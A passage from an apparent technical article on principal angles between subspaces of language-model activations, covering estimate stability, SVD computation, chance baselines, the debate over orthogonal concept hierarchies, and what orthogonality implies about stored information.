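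Sharma and colleagues found that the leading variances in their data were not well separated, and gave this as a reason for keeping more than one component. If the second and third variances are also close, the plane spanned by the first two components will be unstable too.

### Checking whether the estimate is stable

A simple check is to divide the examples for a subject into two random halves, estimate a subspace from each, and compute the angles between the two estimates. Alternatively, the researcher can bootstrap by repeatedly drawing a sample of the original size with replacement and redoing the whole estimation on each one. Split halves share no examples, which makes their agreement easier to interpret, but each estimate uses only half the data.

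These checks are essential for claims about orthogonality because random errors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal to everything. Suppose the true directions for two subjects are a and b, and the estimates have cosines c_A and c_B with them. If the errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, then

cosine between the estimates ≈ c_A · c_B · (a·b)

If a and b are identical but c_A and c_B are both 0.5, the estimates have a cosine of 0.25, which puts them 76° apart. Two equally noisy estimates of a from separate data would also be 76° apart, so the split-half check shows that the large angle comes from noise.

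Sharma and colleagues repeated their whole procedure on bootstrap samples at the eighth layer from the output. The table compares the average overlap score between refits of the same category with the average between different categories at that layer.

| Model | Same category, refitted | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.538 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.306 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.306 |

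They call the subspaces stable because the refits overlap hundreds of times more than random planes would. This shows that the method finds some repeatable structure, but not that it distinguishes the categories. In Mistral-7B, refits of one category are barely more similar to each other than to other categories. The averages also hide differences between pairs of categories. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspaces for deception and sexual content have an overlap score of 0.69, well above the average for refits of a single category.

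More data can improve the estimate of a subspace. Fang and colleagues used samples of different sizes to estimate the directions that their model's reasoning hardly uses, and compared each estimate with one from 4,096 examples. For most layers, the similarity levelled off beyond about 512 examples.

Random halves usually share prompt templates, so a subspace can look stable only because the wording is the same in both. Using different templates in each half tests stability more strictly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their exact subspaces depend on the prompts and on how they defined the categories.

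### Defining principal angles

Given two subspaces A and B, we first look for the unit vector a₁ in A and the unit vector b₁ in B that are closest together. The angle between them is the first principal angle, θ₁. Next, we look for the closest pair a₂ and b₂, with a₂ orthogonal to a₁ and b₂ orthogonal to b₁. Their angle is θ₂. We continue until we run out of dimensions in the smaller subspace:

θ_i = the smallest angle between a unit vector a in A and a unit vector b in B, where a is orthogonal to a₁, …, a_{i−1} and b is orthogonal to b₁, …, b_{i−1}

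The vectors a_i and b_i are the principal vectors. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Knyazev and Zhu, 2012) traces the concept to Jordan in 1875. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains that no single angle can fully describe the relative position of two subspaces in high dimensions. The number of zero angles is the dimension of their intersection, and the subspaces are orthogonal only if every angle is 90°. The angles are unique, but the principal vectors may not be. For instance, if two angles are equal, the corresponding pairs of vectors can be rotated together without changing either angle.

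### Why the cosines are singular values

Searching for each pair of vectors would be slow. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, showed how to compute all the angles at once. First, find an orthonormal basis for each subspace, usually by QR factorisation, and put the basis vectors in the columns of matrices Q_A and Q_B. Then compute the SVD of their product:

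M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B = U Σ Vᵀ

The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ are the cosines of the principal angles.

To see why, write any unit vector in A as a = Q_A x and any unit vector in B as b = Q_B y. Because the bases are orthonormal, x and y also have length 1. The cosine between a and b is

a·b = xᵀ Q_Aᵀ Q_B y = xᵀ U Σ Vᵀ y

Let p = Uᵀx and q = Vᵀy, which again have length 1. The cosine becomes σ₁p₁q₁ + σ₂p₂q₂ + …, which can't exceed σ₁. It equals σ₁ when p and q both have a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, so cos θ₁ = σ₁. For the second pair, the orthogonality condition forces p₁ and q₁ to be zero, so the largest possible cosine is σ₂, and so on for later pairs. The principal vectors are a_i = Q_A u_i and b_i = Q_B v_i, where u_i and v_i are the columns of U and V.

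The same argument shows that a_i and b_j are orthogonal whenever i and j differ, so the principal vectors reduce the comparison to separate pairs of lines. Projecting out A removes only the component of b_i along a_i, which shortens b_i from length 1 to sin θ_i.

With a nonstandard inner product uᵀGv, the bases must be orthonormal under that inner product, and Q_AᵀQ_B becomes Q_AᵀGQ_B.

### An example in four dimensions

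Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the four coordinate directions. The vectors e₁ and e₂ span A. The following two vectors span B:

b₁ = 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₃ and b₂ = 0.1e₂ + 0.995e₄

To three decimal places, b₁ and b₂ have length 1, and they are orthogonal to each other. The dot products between the two bases are

M = [0.8, 0; 0, 0.1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. M is already diagonal, so its singular values are 0.8 and 0.1. The principal angles are arccos 0.8 = 36.9° and arccos 0.1 = 84.3°, and the overlap score is (0.8² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.325.

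We can now rotate B's basis by 45° within B, which gives (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₂ − b₁)/√2. These vectors span the same plane, but the dot products become

M = [0.57, −0.57; 0.07, 0.07]

The singular values are still 0.8 and 0.1, so the principal angles are unchanged. The largest pairwise cosine between basis vectors, however, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.57, which would wrongly put the closest directions 55° apart. The invariance of the principal angles matters because the basis from a probe or from DAS depends on details of the optimisation. The overlap score is also unchanged. It is the sum of the squared entries of M, which is 0.65 for both bases, divided by 2, so computing it doesn't require an SVD.

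The example also shows how relying on an average can lead to a poor steering or deletion choice. Projecting out A removes 64% of the squared length of b₁ but only 1% of b₂'s, and the overlap score of 0.325 is the mean of the two. If B's information for some question lies along b₁, deleting A will damage it far more than the score suggests.

### What principal vectors can identify

Pairs of principal vectors with small angles between them show where two subjects overlap, and a researcher can look for texts whose activations have large components along these vectors. Sharma and colleagues used principal vectors to divide each category's subspace into a shared part and a private part. For every pair a_i and b_i no more than 60° apart, they treated a_i + b_i as a shared direction. They projected these shared directions out of both subspaces and treated the remainder of each as its private part.

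This construction doesn't isolate what is private to each subspace. In the plane containing a_i and b_i, the only line orthogonal to a_i + b_i is the one through a_i − b_i. Both subspaces keep that line, so their supposedly private parts coincide there. When both pairs of principal vectors are within 60°, the two private subspaces are identical.

The interventions by Sharma and colleagues agree with this. In Gemma-2-9B, both pairs of principal vectors for deception and sexual content were within 60°. Removing the private part of either category changed the preference for refusing by −1.12 to −1.14. In Llama-3-8B, for a pair of categories that also had two shared directions, removing one private part changed the preference by 1.68 and 2.30, and removing the other changed it by 1.67 and 2.27. Principal vectors with large angles are better for finding directions specific to one subject.

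### Unequal dimensions

Subspaces A and B have as many principal angles as the smaller of them has dimensions. For example, a line inside a 100-dimensional subspace has a single principal angle with it, which is 0°, and their overlap score is 1. Projecting out the larger subspace deletes everything along the line, but projecting out the line deletes only one of the larger subspace's 100 dimensions. Readers can't tell this asymmetry from the overlap score unless the dimensions of both subspaces are also reported.

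Fang and colleagues divide the sum of the squared cosines by √(mn) instead of by the smaller dimension. Their measure gives the line and the 100-dimensional subspace a similarity of 0.1, and it reaches 1 only when two subspaces are identical.

Adding one dimension to a subspace can turn partial overlap into a shared direction. In the four-dimensional example, adding e₃ to A reduces the first angle from 36.9° to 0°, because b₁ then lies entirely inside A, and raises the overlap score from 0.325 to 0.505.

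If m + n is greater than the dimension d of the whole space, A and B must share at least m + n − d dimensions. In the first layer of the Qwen model, reasoning hardly uses 1,378 of the 2,048 directions. Any two subspaces of this size share at least 708 dimensions, so their similarity can't be lower than 0.51. A high similarity between two estimates is therefore weaker evidence that they agree than it would be for small subspaces.

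### Single-number summaries

Papers often reduce the list of angles to one number. Common choices are the smallest angle, the mean angle, the overlap score and the Grassmann distance, which is √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …) with the angles in radians. The next table gives all four for several sets of angles. Sharma and colleagues measured the pair 5.9° and 88.3° in Llama-3-8B, between the subspace for one category of refused request and the subspace for the decision to refuse. The last two rows compare hypothetical 50-dimensional subspaces.

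| Principal angles | Smallest | Mean | Overlap score | Grassmann distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.9°, 84.3° | 36.9° | 60.6° | 0.325 | 1.61 |
| 55.2°, 55.2° | 55.2° | 55.2° | 0.325 | 1.36 |
| 5.9°, 88.3° | 5.9° | 47.1° | 0.495 | 1.54 |
| 0° once, 90° 49 times | 0° | 88.2° | 0.02 | 11.0 |
| 81.9° 50 times | 81.9° | 81.9° | 0.02 | 10.1 |

The smallest angle is useful for detecting any shared direction, but it doesn't show how much else the subspaces share. It is 0° both for two identical 50-dimensional subspaces and for the pair in the fourth row.

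The mean angle has the opposite weakness. In the fourth row it is 88.2°, which makes the subspaces look nearly orthogonal even though they share a direction. If the model uses that direction for both subjects, deleting one subject could damage the other.

The overlap score predicts how much of a random direction in the smaller subspace disappears when you project out the larger one. One strong alignment and many weak ones can give the same score, as the last two rows show. Feucht and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them, which gives weak alignments more weight. In the four-dimensional example, their measure is 0.45 rather than 0.325, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

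The Grassmann distance grows with the number of dimensions, so it is hard to compare across subspaces of different sizes. The distance between two orthogonal 50-dimensional subspaces is 11.1, and one shared direction lowers it only to 11.0.

The largest principal angle is useful for checking that two estimates of the same subspace agree, because a small value means that every direction agrees. It is misleading as a measure of separability, because subspaces with a largest angle of 88.3° can also have an angle of 5.9°. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, lists the angles from largest to smallest, and according to its documentation the first matches the output of the corresponding MATLAB function. Someone who takes that first value as "the angle between the subspaces" could mistake substantial overlap for near-orthogonality.

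Every angle is easy to report when the subspaces have only a few dimensions. For larger subspaces, a reasonable minimum is the overlap score, the smallest angle and the dimension of each subspace, preferably with a plot of all the cosines.

### Computing small angles accurately

The cosine is nearly flat around 0°. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2, so the cosine of 10⁻⁸ differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this cosine to exactly 1, and arccos then returns zero. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that angles below about 10⁻⁸ typically couldn't be distinguished by their cosines.

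The threshold is much higher in less precise number formats. Rounding the cosines to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, turns every angle below about 3.6° into zero. It is therefore safer to convert activations to double precision before estimating the subspaces.

Sines don't have this problem near 0°, because sin θ ≈ θ. To get them, subtract from the smaller subspace's basis its projection onto the larger subspace. If B is the smaller one, or the two have equal dimensions, this gives

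R_B = Q_B − Q_A(Q_Aᵀ Q_B)

The singular values of R_B are the sines of the principal angles. In the four-dimensional example, the subtraction leaves 0.6e₃ and 0.995e₄, so the sines are 0.6 and 0.995, and arcsin gives 36.9° and 84.3° again.

Near 90° the sine is flat and the cosine is accurate, so neither formula works well for all angles. *Principal Angles Between Subspaces in an A-Based Scalar Product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) combines them in an algorithm that uses sines for small angles and cosines for large ones. The algorithm also accepts inner products other than the standard one. SciPy uses this algorithm. Knyazev warns on the page for his own implementation, *subspacea*, that MATLAB's built-in function still computes some angles inaccurately.

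Plain arccos is accurate enough for angles near 90 degrees. The correction matters mainly when checking whether two estimates coincide or whether one subspace lies inside another.

A poor choice of spanning vectors can cause larger errors. Björck and Golub showed that the sensitivity of the angles depends on the condition number of each matrix of spanning vectors, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.001, 0) are almost parallel, and their condition number is about 2,000. Changing the last entry of the second vector from 0 to 0.001 tilts the plane they span by 45°. Probe weights for two similar classes can be just as close to parallel, and a more accurate SVD won't help if the difference between their directions is mostly noise.

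## Deciding whether the angles differ from chance

Two subspaces chosen at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. If the subspaces for virology and cookery are 89° apart on average, that may be typical for subspaces of their size. An angle counts as evidence only if it differs from the angle expected by chance, which depends on the dimensions of the subspaces, how unevenly activations fill the space, and how the subspaces were estimated.

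### Angles between random subspaces

Take a random unit vector u in d dimensions. Its squared entries add up to 1, and all axes are alike, so each squared entry is 1/d on average. Now take a subspace B of dimension m and turn the axes so that the first m of them span B. The squared length of u's projection onto B is the sum of the first m squared entries, which averages m/d. If A is a random subspace of dimension k, with k no larger than m, each of its k basis vectors is a random unit vector like u. The overlap score is the average squared length of their projections onto B, so

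expected overlap score = m/d

This holds even if only one of the two subspaces is random.

Two random lines in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1°. Much larger cosines are very rare. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound for vectors whose entries are 1/√d with random signs. The probability that two of them have a cosine larger than μ in size is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). With d = 4096 and μ = 0.1, this is about 1 in 400 million. An angle of 84° has a cosine just over 0.1, so it is far too small to expect from two random directions, even though it is close to 90°. The 88° that Gupta and colleagues measured between the clock-time axis and the weekday plane is unremarkable, because a random line and a random plane are typically about 89° apart. Their steering experiment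 provided better evidence.

Larger subspaces contain more directions, so some pair of them is likely to be well aligned by luck. Random matrix theory gives an approximation for the smallest angle:

cos θ₁ ≈ (√(k(d − m)) + √(m(d − k))) / d

For k = m = 16 and d = 4096, the cosine is 2√(16 × 4080)/4096 = 0.125, which gives 83°. For k = m = 512, it is 2√(512 × 3584)/4096 = 0.661, which gives 49°.

| Dimension of each subspace (d = 4096) | Expected overlap score | Smallest angle, approximately |
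|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 83° |
| 128 | 0.031 | 70° |
| 512 | 0.125 | 49° |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 30° |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 0° |

Two random 512-dimensional subspaces would have a smallest angle of 49°, so finding that angle is not evidence that the subjects have something in common. The smallest angle between random subspaces reaches 0° when k + m = d, and the subspaces must intersect when k + m > d.

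The overlap score varies little between random draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 for both the 16-dimensional and the 512-dimensional pairs. A score of 0.130 for the larger pair would therefore be clearly above chance, though the difference would have little practical importance.

Small subspaces have little room to be less aligned than chance. Two lines in 4,096 dimensions would have to be within 0.06° of a right angle to be less aligned than 95% of random pairs, and estimation errors are usually much larger than that. So an angle between small subspaces can show that they overlap more than chance, but in practice not that they overlap less.

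### The claim that hierarchies are orthogonal

Researchers have disagreed about chance levels in the case of word hierarchies. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the causal inner product to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". They treat a category as a set of words, and "mammal" is below "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. After whitening the unembedding vectors, they look for a vector ℓ_animal that has the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. They scale it so that the positive value equals its own squared length. They then prove that, if such vectors exist,

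ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal", ℓ_mammal, is the vector for "animal", ℓ_animal, plus a part orthogonal to it, so the two vectors are not orthogonal. This is desirable because pushing a model towards animal words shouldn't favour mammals over birds. For the same reason, ℓ_animal should also be orthogonal to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.

Park and colleagues tested the theorem on Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each category, they estimated a direction on which the projections of its words were far from zero but close to one another. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as predicted. They found largely the same pattern in LLaMA-3-8B.

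They also computed the effect of adding the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. The reptile-mammal changes varied across pairs of words, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so adding the direction did favour some reptiles over some mammals. This test is not independent of the geometry, because at the last layer the change in log-odds is the dot product between the added vector and the difference between two unembedding vectors.

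### Made-up categories pass the same test

Golechha and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the result is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They found the same orthogonality between words for joy and words for sadness, which should point in opposing directions because they are opposites. They also found it for nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and for an untrained unembedding matrix. They argue that whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors towards being mutually orthogonal, so almost any grouping of words will show the same result.

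In an appendix, Park and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. The parent category contains "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and the child category contains the first three. Suppose the six word vectors are orthogonal, with length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its words. The dot product of the child and parent averages is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6. The squared length of the parent average is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. These are equal, so the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent. This happens because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, whatever the words mean.

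To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words, drawn independently for each category, so many words in the child's sample were missing from the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real unembedding vectors but moved to about −0.2 when they shuffled those vectors among the words. That value is about nine times the size of a typical cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions.

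The arithmetic of averages predicts roughly this value. If the parent has N words, sampling 70% of them raises the squared length of its average from 1/N to 1/(0.7N). The expected dot product between this average and the child's sampled average stays at 1/N. For a child with half of the parent's words, the cosine is −0.24. The real vectors don't show this effect because animal words share a component, which the estimate can recover from any large sample of them.

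Another of their controls replaced each parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from 0. This control is weaker than it looks, because it would give a large cosine even if all categories were orthogonal by chance. If the child's vector and the random category's vector are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting the second from the first leaves a vector that has a cosine of −0.71 with the second. The control does show that a child's vector contains something close to its true parent's vector, which would not be true of unrelated random vectors.

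Park and colleagues also found that the orthogonality disappears if they centre the vectors without whitening them. Someone who accepts the causal inner product would expect this, since the theorem was proved for that inner product. A critic can reply that the whitening produced the orthogonality. The comparison is consistent with both views.

### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

If animal words really do have a common component, it still needs an explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that it comes from how often words appear near each other. They measured this in Wikipedia with

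M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M_ij is zero if the words appear together only as often as independent words would. On average it was highest for neighbours in the WordNet tree, and each further step divided it by about 3.4.

Simple word vectors such as those of word2vec can be built from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Nava and Wyart worked out these eigenvectors for the case where M_ij depends only on the distance between two words in a balanced tree. Swapping the plant and animal branches then leaves M unchanged, so M has eigenvectors that are positive on one branch and negative on the other. Eigenvectors that contrast bigger branches have bigger eigenvalues, so after a first component that varies only with depth, the principal components separate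 animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees, and so on down to single species.

To check this, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. They used the overlap score to compare the subspace of the top k predicted eigenvectors with the subspace of the top k real ones. Each eigenvector has 15 entries, so the chance level is k/15 by the m/d rule. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors scored above this level.

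They also scored above two kinds of shuffle. One exchanged vectors between words across the whole vocabulary. The other kept the same 15 vectors in each tree and only changed which word each belonged to. The second is stricter, because picking 15 words with similar vectors isn't enough to score above it. The result held without whitening, as long as the vectors were centred, so whitening can't fully explain it. The agreement was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, but still above the shuffles.

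Nava and Wyart then built artificial word vectors from only the fitted curve and the tree distances, and repeated Park and colleagues' test with the same 70% sampling. The differences between children and parents were again nearly orthogonal to the parents. The cosine was far from zero when the parents were shuffled, but the subtraction alone would cause much of that, as it does for random categories. The artificial vectors reproduced Gemma's pattern without any language model, which is more informative than the shuffled comparison. Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their theory covers word2vec-style vectors and not the training of transformers, so it shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern but does not rule out other contributions.

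### What is left of the claim

The common component is real. In Gemma-2B, a direction estimated from 70% of a category's words also picked out the remaining 30%, but not when the vectors were shuffled, so chance and overlapping word lists don't explain the result.

Orthogonality adds little to this finding. It appears for nonsense categories when the child's words are a subset of the parent's, and for artificial vectors when similarity falls with distance in the tree, so it is poor evidence that a model has a special way of representing hierarchies. It also doesn't suggest that knowledge about mammals could be separated from knowledge about animals. Deleting ℓ_animal would remove a large part of the vectors for "mammal" and "bird", because both vectors contain it.

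### How many features can be stored and read linearly

Near-orthogonality could also be common because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. Suppose a layer of d dimensions stores N features with values between −1 and 1, and at most s of them are active in any one text. Each feature i has a representation vector a_i, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. Garg and colleagues asked how large d must be for a probe b_i to recover each feature's value to within an error ε. The constants in the last two rows depend on ε.

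| Requirement | Dimensions, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Enough for non-linear decoding | s log(N/s) |
| Enough for linear probes | s² log N |
| Needed for linear probes | (s²/log s) log(N/s) |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few non-zero entries. The other two are the bounds of Garg and colleagues. In all three rows, N can grow exponentially with d while s stays fixed. Doubling the number of active features requires nearly four times as many dimensions with linear probes, but about twice as many with non-linear decoding. The probes still need roughly s² dimensions even with a bias and a standard activation function.

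The sufficient number for linear probes comes from random directions. If every pair of directions has a cosine below ε/s, then s active features can change a probe's reading by at most s × ε/s = ε. The tail bound for random directions then determines how many features fit. For d = 4096 and ε = 0.5, the bound guarantees room for about 28,000 features if at most five are active, but only about 1,200 if six are, which is fewer than the 4,096 that exactly orthogonal directions would allow. These numbers assume the worst case, in which all the disturbances add up, so a real model might store more.

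The proof that so many dimensions are needed uses the matrix of dot products between probes and representation vectors. Its entries should be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. A matrix that close to the identity must have a high rank, but the rank of this one is at most d. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interfere. A theorem about graphs then shows that some probe responds to at least 2s other features, and that at least s of them push its reading in the same direction. When a text activates those s features, the probe's error is larger than ε.

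The bounds constrain the angle between one feature's probe and another feature's representation vector, but the representation vectors themselves can be far from orthogonal to one another. Garg and colleagues show this by starting with nearly orthogonal vectors c_i and adding the same large vector to each, giving representation vectors a_i = c_i + λa*. They build the probes the same way with a different vector, b_i = c_i + λb*, where a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every c_i. With λ = 3, any two representation vectors are only about 26° apart, yet the probes still work if d is large enough. If the vectors must all have lengths near 1 and the error is very small, different features do have to be nearly orthogonal.

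A model under this pressure would give nearly orthogonal directions to features in general, including two facts about the same virus, so a near-right angle between two individual features would be weak evidence that they belong to different subjects.

### A procedure for baselines

No single baseline covers every way in which a misleading angle can arise. A researcher comparing two subjects can use four:

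1. **Random subspaces.** Fill a matrix with independent normal numbers, with d rows and one column for each dimension of the first subspace. Make the columns orthonormal, and compute their principal angles with the second subject's estimated subspace. A thousand repetitions give the spread of the overlap score and of the smallest angle.
2. **Shuffled labels.** To test a claim of overlap, shuffle the class labels within each subject, so that activations for "January" may count as "July", and rerun the whole estimation. To test a claim of separation, pool the texts on both subjects, divide them at random into two groups, and estimate a subspace from each. The real subspaces should be further apart than these.
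3. **Random subspaces with matched covariance.** Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of activations on ordinary text, at the same layer and the same kind of token. Multiply random normal vectors by Σ^(1/2) before making them orthonormal.
4. **Resampling.** Recompute the score on bootstrap samples of the texts, refitting both subspaces each time. The middle 95% of the scores form an interval. If many texts use one template, draw whole templates.

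For the first three, researchers should compare the result with all the baseline scores. If 4 of 999 shuffles are at least as extreme as the real score, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The dispute over hierarchies also shows that a shuffle can preserve the effect it should remove. Shuffling the word vectors left the child's words in the parent's list, and only the 70% samples broke that connection.

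### Why anisotropy makes random subspaces too lenient

The first baseline treats all directions alike, but the variance of activations is concentrated in a few directions, a property called anisotropy. Many ways of estimating a subspace favour those directions, so the subspaces for two unrelated subjects can overlap for that reason alone.

Suppose that in a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten directions hold half the variance equally and the remaining 4,086 share the rest. For two random vectors with this covariance, the mean squared cosine is approximately

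tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 10 × 0.05² + 0.5²/4086 ≈ 0.025

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is about a hundred times the 1/4096 expected without anisotropy, and a typical angle falls from 89° to 81°. Two 16-dimensional subspaces drawn in this way would have an overlap score of about 0.17 instead of 0.004.

A measured score of 0.1 would then be below the matched baseline, meaning that the subjects overlap less than unrelated subspaces do. A researcher who used only the first baseline would report a strong overlap, because 0.1 is 25 times the level for uniformly random subspaces. The same caution applies to the ratio of several hundred that Sharma and colleagues found between their refusal subspaces and random planes.

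A score of 0.004 is ordinary for uniformly random subspaces but very low compared with the matched baseline's 0.17. A score that low might mean that the model represents the subjects separately, but it could also come from noisy estimates or from an analysis step that removed the high-variance directions. The baseline should go through the same steps as the data. If the analysis whitens activations with Σ, for example, the matched baseline becomes the uniform one, because the whitening cancels Σ^(1/2). Nava and Wyart note that a component common to all the vectors can raise the score of the shuffles within each tree, so they centred the vectors by subtracting the global mean.

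Resampling measures how much a score varies, but it doesn't correct the bias caused by noise. For the two noisy estimates of a single direction that were 76° apart, refitting on resampled texts can produce a narrow interval around an overlap score of 0.06 or lower, although the true score is 1. A researcher therefore still needs the split-half check.

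## What orthogonality implies about information

If the subspaces for virology and cookery really are at right angles, and the result isn't due to chance or noisy estimates, an engineer can delete one subspace without changing any coordinate in the other. But orthogonality doesn't determine which information those coordinates carry or what later layers compute from them.

### What a deletion leaves unchanged

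Projecting out a subspace A leaves every linear reading from an orthogonal subspace B unchanged, as the toy activation (3, 1, 2) showed. If the subspaces are only nearly orthogonal, the change in a reading along a unit vector b in B has an upper limit:

|b·P_A h| ≤ cos θ₁ · ‖P_A h‖

where θ₁ is the smallest principal angle, P_A h is the part of the activation h that the deletion removes, and ‖P_A h‖ is its length. At 84° the cosine is 0.105. Deleting a part of length 2 therefore changes a reading in B by at most 0.21, but deleting a part of length 40 can change it by 4.2. Because activations tend to be long in a few directions, the angle alone doesn't predict the side effects of a deletion.

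### Telling features apart without a right angle

A model doesn't need orthogonal directions to keep two features apart, as the toy model with directions 45° apart showed. For any angle θ, suppose an activation stores the values x and y as

h = x a₁ + y a₂, with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (cos θ, sin θ)

Suppose a hidden state h = xa₁ + ya₂ stores two numbers, x and y, along the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (cos θ, sin θ), which are separated by an angle θ. The weights b₁ = (1, −cos θ/sin θ) have a dot product of 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂, so b₁·h equals x even when the directions aren't orthogonal, except at 0° and 180°.

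This requires only linear independence, which means that no direction is a weighted sum of the others. Two subspaces are independent if they share only the origin. Unlike orthogonality, independence doesn't depend on the inner product.

A smaller angle makes the reading noisier. The length of b₁ is 1/sin θ, so if every entry of h has independent noise of size σ, the noise in the reading is σ/sin θ. The multiplier is 5.8 at 10°, 1.15 at 60° and 1.0055 at 84°, so increasing the angle from 84° to 90° reduces the noise in a linear readout by about half a percent. For two subspaces, the largest multiplier is 1/sin θ₁.

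A transformer's arithmetic is deterministic apart from rounding, so "noise" here mostly means the other contents of the activation, which are unlikely to be equally strong in all directions. If the second entry has only a hundredth of the first entry's noise, the multiplier at 10°, relative to the noise in the first entry, falls from 5.8 to 1.002. The multiplier depends on the angle measured after whitening with the covariance of the noise.

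Independence can also be enough for editing. Subtracting (b₁·h)a₁ from h leaves y a₂, so it deletes the first feature and preserves the second, whatever the angle between them. This is an oblique projection, because it removes a component along a₁ but measures that component with b₁, which points in a different direction. Constructing it requires knowing both features, whereas an ordinary projection requires only a₁. The two edits are identical when the features are orthogonal.

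### A hundred small overlaps

Under superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Some features therefore have no probe orthogonal to all the other features' directions, so their readings include interference from other features.

Suppose each feature i has a value z_i and a random direction a_i of length 1, and that a_i also serves as its probe. The reading is

a_i·h = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (a_i·a_j)

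In 4,096 dimensions, each dot product a_i·a_j is positive or negative at random, with a typical size of 1/64. If 100 other features are active with a strength of 1, their contributions partly cancel. The variances add up to 100/4096, so the typical error is

√(100/4096) ≈ 0.16

This is ten times the error from a single feature, even though a typical pair of directions is 89° apart. If all 100 contributions had the same sign, the error would be about 1.6, larger than the feature itself.

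Whether an error of 0.16 matters depends on how precise the reading has to be. If a later neuron's threshold for "on" is 0.5, an inactive feature is wrongly read as on about once in 1,500 cases. With 10,000 inactive features, about seven are wrongly read as on in each activation. With 1,000 active features, the typical error rises to 0.49, and about 16% of the inactive features are wrongly read as on.

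The overlaps are random in this calculation but fixed in a trained model. If two features usually occur together, the same error recurs on each text that contains both, and averaging over texts won't remove it.

### One bit in two places

Even exactly orthogonal subspaces can contain the same information. Suppose a model writes a bit s, which is +1 or −1, along two orthogonal directions, e₁ and e₂, so that h = (s, s). Either coordinate is enough to determine s. Projecting out e₁ leaves (0, s), and a probe can still recover the bit every time.

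The deletion may still affect the model's behaviour. If a later component reads only e₁, it loses the bit, even though the bit can still be decoded from e₂. If the component instead adds the two entries and checks the sign of the sum, its answer doesn't change. A researcher who saw no change might conclude that e₁ was irrelevant, when e₂ also carried the bit.

Even if the second entry agrees with the first only 90% of the time, a probe can recover the deleted bit from the second entry with 90% accuracy. Orthogonality is a property of the directions along which a model stores values, and the values themselves can still be statistically dependent. Knowing the angle between two probes' subspaces therefore can't replace measuring the correlation between their readings.

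### An answer in neither place

In the opposite case, the answer depends on two subspaces together. Let the two entries of h be independent bits x and y, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the answer be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Both bits together determine the answer, but someone who knows only one of them can do no better than guess, because the other is equally likely to match or differ.

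Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, makes the contrast exact.

| What an observer sees | Duplicated bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of e₁ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Contents of e₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Contents of both | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Orthogonal subspaces don't divide the information about an answer into shares. When the two directions carry the same bit, their separate amounts of information add up to more than the total, and deleting e₁ loses no information about the answer. The amounts add up to less than the total when the answer is an exclusive-or, and deleting e₁ then makes the answer unrecoverable.

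Factual questions could have a similar structure. In "the capital of France", a model might represent the country in one subspace and the relation "capital of" in another. Neither subspace alone would determine "Paris". Searching each one separately for the fact would then fail, and deleting the relation would affect answers about many countries.

### What later layers can mix

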